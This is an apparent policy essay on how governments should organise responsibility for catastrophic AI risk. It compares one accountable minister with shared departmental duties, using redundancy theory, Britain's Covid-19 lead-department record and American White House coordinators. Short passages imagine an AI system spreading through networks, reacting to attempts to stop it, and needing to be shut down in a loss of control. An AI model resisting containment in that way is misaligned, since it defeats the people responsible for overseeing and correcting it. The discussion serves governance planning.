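Finally, a named minister gives people somewhere to send a warning. The Institute for Public Relations, in a summary of research on why employees keep quiet, describes a bystander effect at work. Someone who believes that colleagues already know about a problem is less likely to raise it, because speaking up has a downside and the duty to do so seems to belong to everyone. An engineer at an AI company who is alarmed by a test result, and who could write to the cyber agency, the industry ministry, the police or a testing institute, can easily assume that a colleague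 has already told one of them. A published address, with a minister who must reply, removes part of that excuse but doesn't address the fear of losing one's job, which probably keeps more people silent.

### The case for leaving responsibility with departments

Government departments hold the powers and expertise, and the pathways to catastrophe have little in common beyond the AI model. Stopping a biological attack requires people who understand laboratories and the trade in dangerous materials, while coping with mass redundancies requires a working payments system. An AI minister could hire a few experts in each subject, but their advice would mostly repeat what other departments' experts already knew.

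Making one minister responsible for AI risk can also make the rest of the government care less about it. A home affairs minister who has been worrying about AI-assisted terrorism may leave the problem to the new AI minister, move the department's two or three AI specialists to other work, and omit the subject from the next budget bid. The AI minister is then responsible for a larger risk than the government meant to transfer.

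A single owner is also a single point of failure. The minister might be weak, distracted by a scandal, too fond of the industry or mistaken about how fast AI is improving. Under the distributed model, a health minister's indifference to AI does damage mostly within health, whereas an indifferent AI minister can stall work on AI risk across government. Colleagues who might have acted will assume that the AI minister is dealing with it.

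Even a good minister will soon move on. The figures below cover Britain from the start of David Cameron's government in May 2010 to the end of Rishi Sunak's in July 2024. Anyone who left a post and came back counts twice.

| Post | Appointments | Average time in post |
|---|---|---|
| Housing minister | 16 | 11 months |
| Home secretary | 8 | 21 months |
| Health secretary | 8 | 21 months |
| Defence secretary | 7 | 24 months |
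| Prime minister | 5 | 34 months |

The upheavals of 2022, when Britain had three prime ministers, pull these averages down, and housing is a notoriously bad case. But Britain's first two technology secretaries, Michelle Donelan and Peter Kyle, lasted no longer than the rest, at about 17 and 14 months. When Andy Burnham formed his government in July 2026, 13 of the 22 full cabinet members were in new roles, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Some 82 ministers across the government had new jobs, and 24 of them had never been ministers.

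Sharing responsibility gives only limited protection against turnover, even though several ministers are unlikely to all be new at once. If six ministers share a risk and each lasts 21 months on average, one of them changes about every three and a half months, so somebody is nearly always learning the job. Reshuffles also move many ministers in the same week. Turnover, such as the Australian reshuffle that removed Ed Husic, is therefore mainly a reason to have written duties and officials who stay in their posts.

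### Landau's case for redundancy

Administrative reformers have traditionally disliked overlap and, when two offices do the same job, preferred to close one. The American political scientist Martin Landau attacked this habit in his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about American weapons procurement, quotes the article's central claim that, as the mathematician John von Neumann had shown, a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it contains enough spares. Each spare adds a fixed amount to the cost but divides the chance of total failure, so reliability grows much faster than expense.

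The blog Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor, who studied redundancy in government after Landau did. A car has two independent brake circuits, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. Both fail one time in a hundred, and if the car has a third circuit, all three fail one time in a thousand.

Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's further argument that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" cannot detect its own errors. If only one office works on a question, there is no other answer to compare with its own. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million for each, and only found out how excessive that price was when SpaceX offered a launch for under $100 million. Similarly, a government that hears about a model's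 dangers from only one testing team cannot know what that team has missed.

Redundancy in government has some support, but Michael Doran, a law professor, found in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that most scholars want less of it. Those who defend it rely on an analogy with aircraft engines, which holds only if the parts fail independently. Doran also doubted that legislators usually choose redundancy for its reliability. The United States had 82 programmes for improving teacher quality, and more than a dozen federal agencies shared responsibility for food safety, largely because congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions each wanted their own programmes. Similarly, nobody designed the distributed model for AI as a safety net, so it is unlikely to work as one.

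### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the opposing case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the 2001 attacks, experts were urging Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons. The psychologist and designer Don Norman summarised them in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), with examples of his own.

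The first reason is common-mode failure, in which a single event disables all the supposedly separate parts. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, but their lines ran through the same section of fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that section cut all three. The second is shirking. The more people check something, the less carefully each may do it. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the cause, which is plausible but only a guess. The third is overcompensation, when people who feel safer take bigger risks, as drivers may do when they wear seat belts. An industry ministry could similarly approve a more dangerous AI model because it knows that the security ministry will also check it.

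Experiments provide better evidence of shirking than anecdotes do, and *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) reviews several. In two aviation studies, pairs of people detected no more autopilot failures than individuals working alone. In other experiments, people cross-checked the decisions of an automated system in a chemical plant less often when they had a partner. In one of these, the two partners together checked no more decisions than one person alone.

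Researchers have also modelled shirking and common-mode failure. Navid Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a simple security system to which managers keep adding guards, and its results support two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode failure. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) uses game theory to study agencies with their own aims. In the model, extra agencies can help a government whose agencies don't share its goals, because one may do what another refuses to do. They help less if even one agency already shares the government's goals, because the others can leave the work to it. Several agencies may then do worse than one. So a government with a committed AI testing body and five lukewarm departments should be wary of counting on the departments as backup.

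### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of any real department's performance. A department paying full attention has a 0.7 chance of catching a warning sign, such as a test result suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A "relaxed" department expects someone else to be watching, and its chance falls to 0.4.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Warning missed |
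|---|---|---|
| One owner, attentive | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| Two departments, attentive and independent | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Two departments, relaxed and independent | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
| Two attentive departments with the same evidence | 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125²) | 21% |
| Two relaxed departments with the same evidence | 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5²) | 40% |

Landau's case corresponds to the fall from 30 to 9 per cent, and Sagan's to the rise to 36 per cent. Two independent departments do exactly as well as one attentive owner when (1 − *p*)² = 0.3, which puts the chance *p* at about 0.45. Each department can therefore lose roughly a third of its vigilance before a single owner would do better.

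The last two rows assume that both departments read the same report from the same testing body, and that the report identifies the danger only 80 per cent of the time. When it does, an attentive department notices the danger with probability 0.875, which keeps its overall chance at 0.7 (0.8 × 0.875), and a relaxed department notices it with probability 0.5. Two attentive departments together now miss the danger more than twice as often as before. Adding more departments cannot bring the chance of a miss below 20 per cent, because none of them can notice what the report left out. The break-even point also rises, to about 0.52.

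This is close to how most governments would learn about a dangerous AI model. They have one testing institute at best, and it depends on the developers for access. If ten departments receive its briefings, they all rely on one source. A second source, such as an allied country's institute or an independent evaluator, would probably do more good than a second minister.

These figures apply only if one alert department is enough, but often one department has to notice the danger and another has the power to act. If each independently does its part with probability 0.7, the government succeeds only 49 per cent of the time. Acquisition Talk gives a more extreme example: a process of 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. So sharing responsibility can help the government notice danger and still make its response worse. False alarms also become more common.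 If each of two independent departments wrongly raises the alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases, at least one will do so in 19 per cent, and somebody has to decide which alarms to believe.

The example leaves out rivalry, which may make departments more alert than the partners in a laboratory experiment. A security ministry would be embarrassed if the industry ministry spotted a terrorist plot first. But departments compete for credit and territory, and they gain little of either from a warning that may be a false alarm.

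### Three hybrids

The arithmetic suggests that governments should let several bodies look for danger but make one person responsible for ensuring that somebody acts. Doran similarly preferred overlap in designing American programmes to overlap in carrying them out. Governments can combine the two models in at least three ways.

The simplest arrangement is an accountable minister with named supporting ministers. The interior minister might support on biological terrorism and the finance minister on economic disruption, while the accountable minister remains responsible for loss of control and for the developers of the most capable models. Supporting ministers still answer to parliament for their own areas. The accountable minister answers for whether those areas together cover the whole risk, and for pressing colleagues who have done nothing. This makes it harder for other departments to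 neglect the risk, because each has a named minister with a written task. It works only if the accountable minister can demand information and take a refusal to cabinet, since otherwise supporting ministers can ignore requests without consequence.

A government can instead give responsibility for the risk to a cabinet committee, which brings together the ministers who hold the relevant powers and can settle disputes between them. But collective responsibility keeps parliament from knowing who was slow or who objected, which is an example of what Thompson calls the problem of many hands. A prime minister can also stop calling the committee's meetings without announcing it. A committee is more useful when the accountable minister chairs it, although a junior minister would struggle to chair a committee of senior ones.

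The head of government can also take personal responsibility for the risk. Nobody else can give instructions to every minister, and officials respond to requests from the prime minister's office. Britain's AI taskforce shows what this may look like, though its remit is growth and better public services. The taskforce reports to the AI minister and the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. This gives the taskforce good access to senior decision-makers, but if it fails, at least four people could plausibly say that someone else was responsible.

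Prime ministers have very little time, and wars and budgets will often take priority over AI risk. British prime ministers answer questions in the Commons for about half an hour a week, and those questions cover every subject. Making the head of government responsible for AI risk is also the worst arrangement for preventing the leader's own circle from seizing power.

### An AI minister in every department

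The most ambitious British proposal would have created new posts throughout the government. Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London, published it on 9 June 2025 in Ed de Minckwitz's *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*. De Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser, warned that Britain's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures did not match the speed and scale of technological change, that "incrementalism is no longer enough", and that without reform the country risked falling behind economically and geopolitically.

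City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* set out the main recommendations of the 107-page report:

- **An Office for Superintelligence.** Its model is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that publishes Britain's official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is meeting its own fiscal targets. The new office would give expert guidance to public bodies and audit how well prepared the government is.
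- **A superintelligence council.** The prime minister would set it up, and its members would be dedicated AI ministers of state, one from each department. It would produce rolling five-year and ten-year plans.
- **Training.** Senior officials would have to take courses in AI, and new programmes would prepare people for careers in advanced technology.

The proposal had prominent supporters in both main parties. William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword, which called for "reimagining the very structures of government". City AM listed endorsements from Simon Case, who had run the civil service as cabinet secretary; Oliver Dowden, a former deputy prime minister; and Narayan, then a Labour backbencher and previously the party's head of technology policy. Dowden was not a detached judge, because de Minckwitz had been his chief of staff, according to a Policy Exchange profile.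 The report built on recommendations by Matt Clifford, who was advising Downing Street on AI.

The audit office is the best part of the plan. It would give the government a regular outside opinion, and departments tend to prepare better when they know someone will publish the results. It would also be a separate source of evidence if it did its own work instead of just relying on the AI Security Institute. But the comparison with the OBR is weaker than it looks. The OBR judges numerical targets that the chancellor has set, and the chancellor has to explain a missed target to Parliament. AI preparedness has no agreed measure, and under this plan no single minister would have to answer for a bad audit.

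The council has larger problems. A minister of state ranks below the secretary of state who runs the department, so the AI ministers could not commit their departments to anything. The council would have a member from every department, so many that none need feel responsible for the whole, which is the problem of many hands again. The posts would also be hard to fill. A 1975 law allows no more than 95 holders of ministerial office to sit and vote in the Commons, and the Institute for Government counted 92 MPs in Burnham's government. Most of the AI ministers would therefore have to be existing ministers with an extra duty, or members of the Lords. Few of them would still be in the same job when the first five-year plan ended.

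Catastrophe was also probably not the main concern. In *Can AI do it better?*, the article that launched the project, de Minckwitz wrote about moving the civil service "from headcount to horsepower", meaning that AI would do more of its work. Ministers appointed for that purpose would promote AI in every department, much like the chief AI officers in the United Arab Emirates. A government that wants them to deal with severe risk has to make that part of their job and specify who leads them.

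In July 2026, Burnham instead chose a single AI minister, Narayan, who attends cabinet. Narayan had endorsed the plan to have many AI ministers.

### When each model fits

The choice between one accountable minister and shared responsibility depends mainly on whether a competent department already has the powers to manage the risk. Where one does, as with outbreaks or attacks on the power grid, moving the responsibility would take time and lose expertise for little gain. The case for one accountable minister is strongest for loss of control of AI systems and for oversight of the companies building the most capable models, because when departments share these responsibilities, usually none of them takes them on.

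Making one minister responsible also makes more sense when the government has only one source of evidence. Several departments reading the same briefing add little, and each may be less careful because it relies on the others. A country with two or more independent testing bodies gets more from having several departments monitor the risk, provided each department reports its conclusions before comparing them with the others'.

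A government should not name an accountable minister until it can give that person enough rank to be heard in cabinet and a way to make colleagues respond. A minister without these would mostly be there to take the blame. If the only available candidate is a junior minister with no staff, a cabinet committee under a senior chair is probably safer for now. A committee may also be safer in a coalition government, where ministers are reluctant to take instructions from colleagues in other parties and the prime minister may be unable to move them.

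Making the head of government responsible suits a short setup period, when departments are deadlocked or new powers have to pass through parliament quickly. After that, the daily work needs someone with more time. In a very small government, where half a dozen ministers see each other every day, sharing responsibility has far fewer drawbacks, and a written list of who does what may be enough. Larger governments that already have capable departments will usually do best with one minister accountable for the whole risk and named supporting ministers for the pathways, as long as the supporting ministers also have to appear before parliament.

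## Lead departments and the test of Covid-19

The British government already assigns each kind of emergency it expects to a lead department, whose secretary of state answers to Parliament for how well the department has prepared. Covid-19 strained this arrangement more than any event in decades, and a public inquiry later examined why the country had been so badly prepared. Its findings are useful for AI because they show what can happen when a department is responsible for a risk that is too big for it.

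### How a department becomes the lead

British emergency planning assumes that most emergencies are local. Councils, emergency services and utility companies deal with them, and central government steps in only when an event is too large or complicated. One department, called the lead government department, then takes charge of central government's response.

The Cabinet Office usually gives the lead to the department that already makes policy on the subject and employs the experts. The Treasury makes policy on banks, for example, so it also leads on disruption to financial services.

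The lead department is responsible for every phase of risk management, from anticipation to recovery, unless the Cabinet Office gives a phase to another department. The UK Government also expects it to work out which other departments an emergency would affect, make sure they know their roles and coordinate them throughout. But being the lead department does not give it the power to order the others to act. A health secretary can ask the education secretary to plan for school closures, and can complain to the prime minister if nothing happens.

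The Cabinet Office also runs COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the government's crisis machinery, and helps lead departments plan for the knock-on effects of the most severe risks. If an emergency has no obvious lead department, as could easily happen at the start of a novel AI emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which one should take it. Until that is decided, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response itself and leads it where necessary.

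### A list with no entry for AI

The government's August 2023 list had 46 types of emergency, including dam failures, plant pests and trouble at sporting events, but AI was not among them. The list left out a few types for reasons of national security.

Many emergencies involving AI would still have had a lead department, because much of the list is organised by what has been hit rather than by what caused it. If a cyberattack stopped the banks, the Treasury would lead, and if it cut off the electricity, the energy department would, whether a person or an AI system had launched it. The Home Office would lead on most malicious releases of a pathogen.

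The list works less well when one cause hits several sectors at once. Severe space weather, for example, can damage satellites and power grids. The Met Office identified the risk, but three departments then led on satellites, aviation and electricity, and none led overall. An AI system spreading through many networks would also affect several sectors, and unlike a solar storm, it might react to attempts to stop it. Each department could look after its own sector without anyone dealing with the system itself.

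The list has changed since then. The government publishes it on the Cabinet Office page *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), which was last updated on 26 November 2026. Readers can check that version to see whether AI now has a lead department.

Britain could easily miss a risk that no department is responsible for. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July, each risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment belongs to a lead department, which estimates how likely it is in the next two to five years and how much harm it would do. It is unclear who would assess a risk that has no lead department. The report lists AI among the country's longer-term challenges and mentions jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes, but not loss of control.

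### The health department's pandemic

The health department led on pandemics in England in every phase. It was the obvious choice because it had the chief medical officer, responsibility for the National Health Service, public health laws and long experience of influenza. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in the UK.

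Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the systems for civil emergencies had "failed their citizens". Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Hallett accepted that it made sense to put influenza first, as the biggest predictable threat, but thought planners had effectively excluded everything else. Four large outbreaks of dangerous infectious disease had stopped short of a pandemic earlier in the century, and coronaviruses had caused three of them.

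The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. The strategy covered only one type of disease, with too little on prevention and little on how the response itself would affect the economy and society. The country also lacked a testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly.

In October 2016 some 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers warned officials that Britain's plans and capabilities could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. Some, such as the need for more capacity in social care, would have been useful in almost any pandemic. Hallett found that the government had not learned enough from its exercises or from past outbreaks.

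Too many bodies shared responsibility for acting on the lessons. Hallett called the emergency planning structures "labyrinthine". After Cygnus the government created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the health department and the Cabinet Office co-chaired. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took staff away from pandemic work, and the board did not meet for about a year from late 2018. In July 2019 the government also closed the ministerial subcommittee that oversaw this kind of threat.

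The lead department therefore shared the blame. The Cabinet Office co-chaired the board, and the government as a whole had decided that Brexit was more urgent. Ministers also failed to challenge the advice they received, which Hallett found was often distorted by groupthink. Most ministers had no training in civil emergencies.

Once the virus arrived, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) had to lead the response to an emergency that closed schools, businesses and places of worship. Michael Gove, the former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

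This doesn't prove that another structure would have saved more lives. Britain entered the pandemic with high levels of chronic illness and hospitals close to capacity, and Hallett agreed with expert witnesses that nobody could expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. Covid-19 is good evidence that an expert lead department isn't enough in a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about what should replace it.

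### Hallett's proposals and the government's reply

Hallett made ten recommendations and wanted the government to carry out all of them together. One was to abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies, which affect every part of government and society. Lead departments could still handle floods and train crashes.

| What Hallett recommended | What the government has done |
|---|---|
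| Abolish lead departments for whole-system emergencies | Kept them, with a larger role for the Cabinet Office |
| Create one cabinet-level committee, chaired by the leader or deputy leader of the government | Set one up in July 2024, chaired by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster |
| Create an independent statutory body to give strategic advice | Made no commitment in its formal reply; later tried out panels of outside experts |
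| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held Exercise Pegasus, the largest in the country's history |
| Publish a report within three months of each exercise | Planned to publish the Pegasus report in winter 2026 |

The UK Government said in its formal reply that it would consider the recommendations as part of a wider review of resilience. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster (usually the senior Cabinet Office minister), said the government "broadly agrees" with them. But ministers refused to abolish the lead department model or give the Cabinet Office the leading role, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

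The government's account of its progress is a little generous. In an implementation update, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation for a single committee as closed. The committee exists and can make collective decisions, but Hallett had asked for the prime minister or deputy prime minister to chair it, and neither did. That matters when the committee has to overrule a senior secretary of state.

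### The Resilience Action Plan

The UK Government (2025) set out its alternative in its July 2025 Resilience Action Plan. Lead departments would still be responsible for every risk, because they had the best understanding, relationships and means to act. In a whole-of-system crisis, the Cabinet Office would add "stronger leadership" by coordinating the response and getting decisions made quickly.

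The plan gives the example of a national power cut. The energy department, as lead, would work with the company that runs the electricity system to restore power. Every other department would deal with the effects in its own sector, such as hospitals or schools. The Cabinet Office would share out scarce resources, keep ministers informed, organise their decisions and send emergency alerts to the public. This would leave the energy department free to concentrate on the cause of the emergency, something the health department could hardly do in 2020.

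The Cabinet Office would also do more before a crisis. It already co-chaired boards on several catastrophic risks with the lead departments. It had also written thresholds into some plans for when it would take over the central response, so that officials would not have to argue about this during a crisis.

The plan included two promises about accountability. The government would publish what it expected of lead departments, including what good preparation looks like, and departments would have to explain in their annual reports and accounts how they were managing their risks. The second promise could be more useful to Parliament, because a select committee could compare one year's explanation with the next and question the minister and the accounting officer about any lack of progress.

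The government has done some of this. In 2025 it merged its teams for long-term resilience and crisis response into one COBR Directorate. That December it piloted the panels of outside experts that are meant to examine its readiness for the worst emergencies. The Cabinet Office published its 79-page *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) on 26 November 2026, some sixteen months after the promise to set out these expectations. The progress report of July 2026 did not mention the promised explanations in annual accounts.

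Ministers still defend the model. In a June 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister told the Commons that making a single department responsible for each risk keeps the work with people who have the relevant expertise. That is true, but the health department's ample expertise in 2019 did not ensure that the country was prepared for Covid-19.

### McGuinness's defence

Paddy McGuinness, the deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, gave a better defence to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 9 July 2026. He made three arguments (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

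His simplest point was that departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the public bodies that use them. A government therefore has to work through departments unless it is willing to move all those powers elsewhere.

He also thought it dangerous to concentrate everything in one place, because the country might then be "able to do one thing at once". A prime minister usually faces several crises, and separate departments can work on them at the same time. Finally, he argued that in a war, civilian departments would have to support the armed forces across many sectors and regions.

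McGuinness was defending a system he had helped to run, and Cygnus took place while he was responsible for resilience. But later events support his argument against concentrating responsibility in one department. Work on pandemics suffered when the centre of government was absorbed in Brexit, and a single resilience department under the same political pressure might have dropped even more of its work.

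The other witnesses wanted to keep the lead department model despite knowing its faults. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, recalled that departments would agree a position in the Cabinet Office, and then the lead department's minister would do something quite different. She had designed the National Security Council, the cabinet committee on security, partly to stop this. But she knew of no better alternative to lead departments, because the money belongs to the accountable secretary of state.

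Ed de Minckwitz, whose plan for an AI minister in every department appeared a year earlier, said departments could not be left to "mark their own homework". He had also seen departments assume they need not worry about how a risk would affect them if another department owned it. Sagan warned about this kind of relaxation, and naming a lead department can encourage it.

McGuinness told the committee that he had held little authority over departments. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, talk to the Treasury about departments' budgets, and get the prime minister to reprimand a secretary of state. "That was it", he said. All three powers depended on the prime minister's support, so a lead department without that support would have even less authority.

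The witnesses disagreed about whether a minister for resilience would help. De Minckwitz wanted a named minister with enough time for the job. McGuinness replied that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster already had the role, and that junior ministers "cannot make government shift" without senior backing. In November, the National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) called for a more senior post, a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, with a chief resilience officer of the highest civil service rank. The committee's full report, *Are we ready?* (2026), criticised dozens of plans and committees that mostly did not connect with one another, and concluded that "What's missing is leadership".

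### What carries over to AI

McGuinness's argument about statutory powers is convincing for dangers that departments already manage. If AI helps a terrorist release a pathogen, the government will need the Home Office and the health department, and it would be foolish to rebuild their powers elsewhere. The argument is much weaker when applied to the companies that develop the most capable models. Where no department has the power to inspect a developer or stop a dangerous system, Parliament has to create that power, and can give it to whichever minister is best placed to use it.

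In an AI emergency, the health department could look after hospitals and the Treasury could look after banks, while the Cabinet Office coordinated them. But somebody would also have to deal with the source, as the energy department does in a power cut. In a loss of control, that would mean working with the developer to find out what the AI system is doing and shut it down. If a government hasn't chosen a department for this job, its plan covers only the effects of the emergency.

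A lead department for AI would also be likely to repeat the health department's mistake over influenza, because experts tend to plan for the version of a danger they know best. A cyber agency would expect a hacker, which is what Australia's procedures were designed for in the Medicare breach, and a technology ministry might expect a faulty product. The health department made its mistake despite a long record of outbreaks. Hallett could list ten major epidemics and pandemics before Covid-19, going back to 1889, with estimated death tolls. She wanted planners to rely less on a single reasonable worst case and to consider a wider range of scenarios. This matters even more for AI, because nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

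Existing leads can still do much without predicting exactly what AI will do. McGuinness argued that businesses prepare better when the government asks them to keep a service running whatever happens, because they tend to dismiss a specific threat as unlikely. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better protected against criminals, software faults and AI systems. But this kind of preparation only limits the damage. Nobody can stop new viruses from emerging in animals, so pandemic planners must concentrate on coping with them. Governments have more chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, since people build the systems and decide when to release them. The 2023 list put prevention, preparation and emergency response in one column, usually under one lead. For AI, prevention needs its own lead, or at least to be a separate duty.

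An AI emergency could also move faster than Covid-19 did. Governments had weeks between the first reports of Covid-19 and the worst decisions, and Britain used them poorly. De Minckwitz told the Lords committee that the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw had fallen from nine months in 2022 to nine hours. If an AI emergency moves at that speed, the government may not have time to follow its procedure for finding a lead department when none is obvious.

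Giving the job to the Cabinet Office, where AI policy moved in July 2026, would shorten that procedure. It would also make one department responsible for preparing for an AI emergency, coordinating everyone else during it, and judging how well lead departments had prepared. Someone outside the Cabinet Office would then have to assess its work, and the independent statutory body that Hallett proposed would have been well suited to that.

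## Appointing a senior official to coordinate: the American record

Few coordinators anywhere have much more authority over departments than Paddy McGuinness had in Britain. American presidents have appointed so many coordinators that journalists call them "czars", and Congress has written several of the posts into law. A government thinking of giving AI risk to a senior official instead of a minister can learn from the posts that became useful and from those that sat empty.

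### What a coordinator can and cannot do

A coordinator's basic power is to bring departments together. When several departments each handle part of a problem, someone has to get them to agree on who will do what, record what they agreed and follow up later. A coordinator also advises the head of government, which is most useful before a decision and when other advisers represent departments with interests to protect.

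Some coordinators can also review budgets. American departments send their spending plans to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, and a coordinator who sees the plans first can object. Most coordinators can only comment, but the "drug czar", who directs the Office of National Drug Control Policy, must certify whether each department's drug budget is adequate. In 1997 Barry McCaffrey, then the drug czar, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget, asked for $141 million more and got part of it.

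Coordinators usually can't give departments orders. To get a department to act, they have to persuade its head or appeal to the president, and presidents soon tire of such appeals. Coordinators also rarely have regulatory powers. A coordinator responsible for AI could tell the president that a model was too dangerous to release, but couldn't inspect the developer, fine it or stop the release.

Coordinators may not have to answer to the legislature. In early 2002 senators from both parties wanted Tom Ridge, the White House homeland security adviser, to testify about a budget request of about $38 billion. The White House refused because Ridge was a presidential adviser whom the Senate had not confirmed. The dispute strengthened the case for a homeland security department, which Congress created that November. Ridge became its first secretary and had to appear before committees.

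A coordinator still has advantages over a new minister or department. A president can appoint one in a day, no staff have to move, and the experts keep their powers.

### The coordinator for weapons of mass destruction

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 warned that terrorists were seeking nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In a 2007 law based on its recommendations, Congress created the post of coordinator to prevent the spread of such weapons, with an office in the Executive Office of the President. The president would nominate the coordinator and a deputy, and the Senate would confirm them. The coordinator would be the president's main adviser on the subject, write a national strategy, lead the departments' joint work and oversee a combined budget. The energy, defence and state departments would keep their own programmes, such as those that secured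 nuclear material abroad.

President George W. Bush signed the law but left office in January 2009 without nominating anyone for the post. His administration had never wanted it and thought existing officials were already doing the work. In December 2008 a bipartisan commission created by the same law predicted that, without urgent action, terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It urged the next president to name a principal adviser in the White House.

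Barack Obama appointed a coordinator almost at once, but he didn't use the statutory post. Gary Samore joined the National Security Council staff with a similar title but without Senate confirmation or a separate office. He had a president who cared about the subject, which was more useful than either. In April 2009 Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Samore led the American preparations for a summit in Washington a year later, which 47 countries attended and where Ukraine agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium.

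Samore left in 2013, and his successor also had to cover defence policy. The job depended on one president's interest, so later presidents had no obligation to keep it.

### The National Cyber Director

The White House had a cyber security coordinator until 2018, when John Bolton, President Donald Trump's national security adviser, abolished the job. Two years later a commission that Congress had set up recommended a stronger replacement. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in a defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021. Trump had vetoed the bill over other provisions, but both houses overrode the veto.

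The Senate must confirm the director, who advises the president, coordinates national cyber policy and reports to Congress every year. The director also reviews departments' cyber budgets and tells the departments and the president's budget office whether the plans fit the national strategy. The law leaves the departments' powers intact and bars the director from interfering in criminal investigations or military operations. Congress expected an office of about 75 people, far larger than a typical adviser's.

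The office started slowly. The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in June 2021, but Congress gave the office no proper budget until November, when it included $21 million for it in an infrastructure law. Inglis also had a rival in Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, who already worked on many of the same issues and was closer to the president's daily business.

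The office's best product was probably its list of more than 65 tasks for carrying out the national cyber strategy, which the White House published in March 2023. Each task had a responsible agency and a deadline, so anyone could see which agency was late, though the director still couldn't order it to finish. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticized the strategy and the list for having few measures of results. That criticism is fair, because an agency can complete every task on a list without making anybody much safer.

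The post has survived a change of president, but with gaps between confirmed holders. Inglis left in February 2023, and the Senate did not confirm a successor until December. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the Senate confirmed Sean Cairncross in August.

### The White House pandemic office

The pandemic office also had an informal predecessor. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Obama set up a global health security team on the National Security Council staff. Bolton merged it into a larger team in 2018, which critics raised repeatedly once Covid-19 arrived. In December 2022, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute to try to prevent this from happening again.

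The director advises the president on biological threats and coordinates federal preparations, but the health department keeps its powers. The law allowed a staff of only about 25, and the president could appoint the director without Senate confirmation. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and surgeon. Its work included the spread of bird flu in dairy cattle.

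Friedrichs left when the administration changed in January 2025. Trump chose Gerald Parker, an experienced biosecurity official, to lead White House work on the subject, but Parker resigned that July. By then news organisations were reporting that the office had little or no staff. The president had stopped using the office, though Congress had not repealed the law.

### Why some posts worked

| | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyber security | Pandemics |
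|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 2007 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Senate confirms the head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planned staff | A small office | About 75 | About 25 |
| Budget role | Oversees a combined budget | Reviews departments' plans | Mainly advice |
| What happened | Bush left it empty; Obama used an adviser instead | Presidents of both parties filled it, with gaps | Active for about 18 months, then nearly empty |

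A president's interest in the office seems to matter more than its legal basis. Samore, working without a statute, accomplished more than an unfilled statutory post could. Congress can create an office and pay for it, but it has no practical way to force a president to nominate anyone or to listen to the person appointed.

Senate confirmation is a limited safeguard, since the weapons post required it and still stayed empty. It also slows appointments, as the ten-month gap in the cyber post showed. But once somebody is confirmed, committees have a person to question, which is worth a delay if an experienced deputy can do the job in the meantime.

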